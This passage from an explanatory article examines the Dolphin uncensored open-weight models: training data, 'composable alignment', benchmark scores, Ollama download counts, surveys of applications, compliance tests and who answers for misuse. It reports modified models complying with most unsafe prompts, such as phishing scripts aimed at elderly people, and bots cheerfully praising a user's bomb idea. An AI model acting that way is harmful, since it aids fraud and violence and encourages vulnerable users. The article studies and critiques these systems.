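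Three weeks at 20 requests a minute comes to about 605,000 requests, and two days at 200 a minute comes to 576,000. These figures are close to each other but far below the five million. Either each request covered eight or nine conversations, or the timings refer to only part of the data. The five million figure is plausible, since the four labelled datasets on the Quixi AI page add up to about 5.5 million examples.

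Cerebras also counts sexual content among the "unwanted elements" that the team can filter out, which is odd for a project whose founder had defended erotic role-play. It is unclear whether the team removed it from Dolphin 3.0. Since the labels are public, anyone who disagrees with the selection can make their own, which is closer to Hartford's original idea than a single filtered dataset would be.

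One of the two Mistral versions, Dolphin 3.0 R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. FriendliAI, which hosts a copy, reports that the team trained it for three passes on 800,000 examples of such reasoning. It works best with almost no randomness in its word choice. With more, it may reconsider and abandon a correct answer. The suggested system prompt lists the model's values as "freedom, enabling the user, and complying with the user's requests". These are Hartford's values, but a deployer can read them in the prompt and delete them.

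### "You decide the alignment"

The earlier case for uncensored models was largely about personal freedom. The Dolphin 3.0 card addresses businesses. Hartford and colleagues make four complaints about hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- The provider controls the system prompt and changes it at will, which can break a customer's software.
- It also controls the model versions, and may alter or retire one that a business relies on.
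- Its alignment is the same for everyone and doesn't suit each application.
- The provider can see every query and might use the data.

They promise that with Dolphin the "system owner" controls all of this. But any open-weight model solves most of these problems, so only the complaint about alignment is a reason to choose Dolphin in particular. A business that downloads Meta's own chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, can also keep a fixed version, set its own system prompt and keep its queries private.

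In the 3.0 card, Cognitive Computations drops its earlier advice to add a separate alignment layer and instead tells deployers to set the tone and rules in the system prompt, which the model "will try its best to follow". It warns that without a system prompt, Dolphin may default to behavior the owner doesn't want. Composable alignment therefore depends on how reliably the model follows the system prompt.

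The card's example is a programming assistant whose system prompt tells Dolphin to write code only in Go, even when a user requests another language. The user then asks for a Python version of A*, a method for finding the shortest route. This is a sensible test, because the owner and the user want different things and a program could easily check whose instruction the model followed. But the card stops before the model's reply, as Hartford's Navy example did in 2023. In Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 3B*, the sections for sample outputs and test results both read "TBD". Even a correct answer would show little about values, since no model has been trained to refuse a request because of the programming language it asks for.

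There are independent scores for the Llama 3.1 8B version on Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), was no longer taking submissions as of 13 March 2025. Dolphin 3.0 averaged 24.97 over six tests. The number looks worse than it is because, as *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, the leaderboard measures scores from the level of random guessing:

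adjusted score = 100 × (raw − guess) / (100 − guess)

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Dolphin's adjusted score of 4.36 means it answered about 28 percent correctly, barely better than chance. For IFEval and the maths test, a copy of the table at Hugging Face shows the same raw and adjusted scores, as expected for tests where guessing rarely produces a correct answer.

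*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the leaderboard's raw scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta built on the same base model. The table converts Dolphin 3.0's scores to the raw scale where necessary. It omits the other two tests, BBH and MuSR, because each mixes tasks with different guessing rates. Dolphin 2.9.4's figures come from its makers' run, and its IFEval score here is the average of the two strict counts.

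| Test | Dolphin 2.9.4 | Dolphin 3.0 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 28.9 | 76.2 | 79 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard school maths) | 9.8 | 10.5 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam with ten options) | 29.3 | 29.9 | 38 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.0 | 28.3 | 27 |

All three models share a base, so the differences come mostly from fine-tuning. Between 2.9.4 and 3.0, Dolphin's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by 47 points, while its other scores barely improved. Test settings, such as whether the software put the questions into ChatML, could explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. Dolphin 3.0 also beat the far larger Qwen2 72B edition of 2.9.2 on IFEval, where the larger model scored 40.38, but did worse on the other five tests.

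Dolphin 3.0 follows instructions almost as well as Meta's chat model but solves only about half as many hard maths problems, even though its training data includes a lot of maths. Someone who chooses Dolphin for its freedom gives up some ability.

IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions on things like length and format when no user is asking for the opposite. It doesn't measure whether a model obeys its system prompt. A model could write exactly 400 words on request and still drop the owner's rules as soon as a user objected. Testing the promise in the 3.0 card would require giving the model many system prompts, some stricter than its defaults and some looser, and counting how often it followed them while users asked for the opposite. None of the six leaderboard tests does this or counts refusals. Meta's model, which Meta trained to refuse some requests, scored slightly higher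 on IFEval than Dolphin did.

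## How Dolphin spread through Ollama and what it was used for

Dolphin 3.0 scored below Meta's chat model on three of four tests, yet Ollama had counted 3.8 million downloads of it by April 2026. Nobody can directly observe what people do with a model on their own computers, so the evidence of Dolphin's spread and use comes from download counts and from published programs that include it.

### Installation with one command

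Ollama maintains a library of models that its program can download by name. On a computer with Ollama installed, the command `ollama run dolphin3:8b` downloads the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin 3.0 and opens a chat with it. In this command, `dolphin3` is the model's name and `8b` selects the version.

Ollama's Dolphin download includes the model's parameters, the ChatML template, the markers that end an answer, a default system prompt and the licence. Someone who downloads a bare model file has to pick one of many quantised versions and find out which conversation format it uses, because a model given the wrong format tends to answer badly. Ollama makes both choices in advance. Its standard copy of Dolphin 3.0 takes 4.9 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while its copy of the largest Mixtral-based Dolphin, with 141 billion parameters, is listed at 100 GB.

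Ollama's page for the model repeats the line "You are the one who decides the guidelines". The default system prompt contains no guidelines, so a person who runs the command and starts chatting is using the model without having set any. Composable alignment depends on users adding their own guidelines, and one-command installation makes that step easy to skip.

### What the download counts show

Ollama counts each download from its library as a pull. In December 2025, it listed eight Dolphin models with about 6.6 million pulls in total, just over half of them for Dolphin 3.0.

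| Name in the library | Built on | Pulls |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 million |
| dolphin-phi | Microsoft's Phi, 2.7B | 852,400 |
| dolphin-mixtral | Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 774,900 |
| dolphin-llama3 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 638,000 |
| dolphin-mistral | Mistral 7B | 460,600 |
| tinydolphin | TinyLlama 1.1B | 194,500 |
| dolphincoder | StarCoder2 7B and 15B | 141,100 |
| megadolphin | Dolphin 2.2 70B, interleaved with itself to make 120B | 58,600 |

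The Mixtral version was the best known of the early Dolphins, but the much smaller Phi version has more pulls, probably partly because it runs on almost any computer. Size can't be the only reason, since tinydolphin is even smaller and has less than a quarter of the Phi version's pulls.

The pull count for dolphin-mixtral kept growing long after the model's release, from 473,000 in January 2025 to 774,900 in December. Other software may be part of the reason, because each new installation of a program with dolphin-mixtral specified in its code can pull the model again. Pulls of dolphin3 slowed from an average of more than 300,000 a month in its first eleven months to about 300,000 in total between December and April.

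The number of pulls can't be converted into a number of users. A developer who sets up a fresh cloud machine every morning may add a pull a day, while a company that downloads the model once for 200 employees adds one. Sokhansanj gives the same warning about Hugging Face download counts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025).

Download counts can be misleading. Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision*, which appears to come from dphn, the group that now publishes Dolphin, claims over 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. It says more than 4.6 million of these are for a single version, Dolphin 2.9.1 on the Chinese model Yi 1.5 34B. That model takes up about 68 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it is hard to believe that millions of people downloaded it in one month. Automated systems probably account for most of the total.

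### Programs built on Dolphin

Published software gives a better idea of what people wanted Dolphin for. The most detailed survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face and for programs that use them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their GitHub searches combined model names, keywords and topic tags, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and returned 44,705 candidates. After classification, the researchers kept 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

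Dolphin powered 499 of these applications, or 30 percent. The share is approximate because a language model classified the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. The researchers also searched by model name, which favours families they already knew about. Applications that only recommend an uncensored model were counted too, so some of the 499 may rarely run Dolphin.

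Most of the 499 Dolphin applications were probably small. They averaged fewer than nine GitHub stars each (a star is roughly a public bookmark). Their total was below the 4,264 stars given to the 109 applications that used another producer's uncensored models, the highest total for any model family that 10a Labs could identify.

10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its place in Ollama's library, and secondarily to the large number of models its makers have published. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications, compared with 14 percent for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Timing also supports this explanation. Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before a new automated tool caused a surge in the supply of uncensored models, so that surge can't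 have started it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't separate Ollama's effect from Dolphin's head start. Hartford had been releasing Dolphin models since 2023, and developers may have picked a name they already knew. Applications built on ordinary models may also have multiplied in 2025, but 10a Labs didn't include them for comparison. A stronger test would track how many applications used a model before and after it entered Ollama's library.

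Across all the uncensored models in the survey, including Dolphin, general chatbots made up 37 percent of applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16 percent each. Another 92 applications were for sexual role-play or storytelling. A chart in the study breaks the categories down by model family.

Across all the models together, 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. It called the other 75 percent ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless software, so even an ordinary document summariser would count as ambiguous.

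The malicious category is broad too. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include the erotic role-play that Hartford defends. The survey found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of them were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would have to come from other categories. The 25 percent figure shows that there are more than a handful of cases of misuse, but it can't be used as Dolphin's misuse rate.

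### How readily uncensored models comply

Sokhansanj tested how modified models answer harmful requests, which an application's description doesn't show. He found 8,608 repositories of modified models from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face and chose 20 models to represent the main families and sizes. He gave these and five unmodified models 50 unsafe prompts, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models.

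GPT-5 judged the answers here too, but Sokhansanj checked its judgments against his own labels for 300 of them. His labels matched GPT-5's on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases. These results are therefore more trustworthy than the classifications in the 10a Labs survey, though they come from only 20 models.

None of the 20 models was a Dolphin model. The closest was an older uncensored WizardLM model from Cognitive Computations, so the 80 percent average is weak evidence about any particular Dolphin release. The modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts, which fits Hartford's experience that some refusals survived his filtering.

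The prompts are also relevant to his argument that alignment reflects a particular culture. Sokhansanj based some of them on Chinese regulations, including a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Few people outside China would call that unsafe. But for prompts that asked for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75 percent in the modified ones, and cultural differences explain little of that increase.

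### Who answers for misuse

Hartford holds that users are responsible for what they generate, as they are for what they do with a knife. This is simplest to apply when one person downloads Dolphin and uses it alone. It is harder to apply to the 110 applications 10a Labs found that connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with a bot that somebody else has set up. They may not know which model writes the answers or what its system prompt says. Composable alignment lets whoever deploys the model set its limits, so by Hartford's reasoning the bot's developer should share the responsibility.

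According to 10a Labs, the developers of the malicious tools supplied the harmful behaviour through prompts, interface design and connections to other software, without modifying the model any further. This is composable alignment with bad values, because the deployer took a compliant model and added a harmful purpose. Hartford can reply that the law should punish the deployer, though it can do so only after the harm has happened and only if someone identifies the person responsible.

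A model's maker also can't take back a release. The survey found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Other accounts made most of the copies, so deleting an original leaves its copies online. Developers therefore have their best chance to limit misuse before release, which weakens the case for leaving everything to users.

Dolphin also has legitimate uses. Hartford mentioned novelists, role-players and curious readers, and Dolphin's white paper adds the historical study of propaganda, research on content moderation, and questions about sensitive health topics. Some people who worry about uncensored models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the American broadcaster NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a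 counterterrorism research centre, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

Hunter worried most that uncensored models would encourage users' dangerous ideas. He described them cheerfully praising a user's idea of building a bomb, and feared the effect on someone with no other social contact. The comparison with a knife doesn't cover this risk, because a knife cannot encourage its owner. Hunter was not talking about Dolphin, but his concern is relevant to it. Hartford wanted Dolphin to care about its users' feelings, and he had to repair version 2.2 partly because it was too compliant.

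These arguments support different policies for different uses. Users can reasonably take responsibility for fiction or private role-play on their home computers, but a developer who offers a bot to strangers has less excuse for leaving out limits.

### Quixi AI, dphn and the Venice edition

In 2025, the Dolphin models moved to a Hugging Face account separate from that of Hartford's group. In June, the group's account was still called Cognitive Computations and linked to Hartford's website, but a user named dphnAI was already updating Dolphin models there. By September, the group had become Quixi AI and was directing visitors to the dphn account for Dolphin. Older models moved too, including the Phi-2 version of Dolphin 2.6 by Hartford and Fernandes.

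It is unclear who runs dphn. The Dolphin profile under which its models are maintained links to dphn.ai but names no person. A pitch deck from Dolphin Network, apparently the same group, lists "Luke as CEO", without a surname, and five technical staff. It does not mention Hartford. The white paper describes a "DAO", an organisation run through a digital token, with no company shares.

10a Labs treats dphn as the account of Dolphin's creator, but Hartford's public pages don't confirm that he still has a role in it. In May 2026 he described himself on his blog as the creator of Dolphin and said he was building a programming language. He still uses the Dolphin name to some extent, since Quixi AI lists a dataset called dolphin-distill, with 11.6 million examples.

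The best-known model from the new group is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned it. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) credits dphn.ai with developing it in collaboration with the company, starting from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. Early Dolphins usually started from base models, but Mistral AI had already trained the Mistral model to follow instructions, so the developers had to change the behaviour of a finished chat model.

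10a Labs cites Venice's own figure of 2.2 percent for the Venice edition's refusal rate. This figure isn't comparable with Sokhansanj's results, because refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. The model spread in the same way as its predecessors. The survey found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face and 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice's paid service.

According to the model card reproduced in *Experimental layer-wise quantization of cognitivecomputations/Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition*, Venice also made the model the default for all its users. Venice has more than a million users, who send about 60,000 prompts an hour, according to the white paper.

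Hartford concedes that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and the white paper repeats this almost word for word. Yet the first achievement it lists is an uncensored model for Venice, a public service. Venice could add its own limits to the model, as composable alignment allows, but advertising it as uncensored suggests that few users expect any.

The group has since made more models for the company. Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes a version for role-play and adventure stories, made by further training the 24B edition on eight Nvidia B200 chips. The white paper also lists Dolphin S1, a line whose alignment level developers can set for each request. That would be closer to Hartford's idea than a model that is simply uncensored by default, but none of the four releases the paper highlights belongs to the S1 line.
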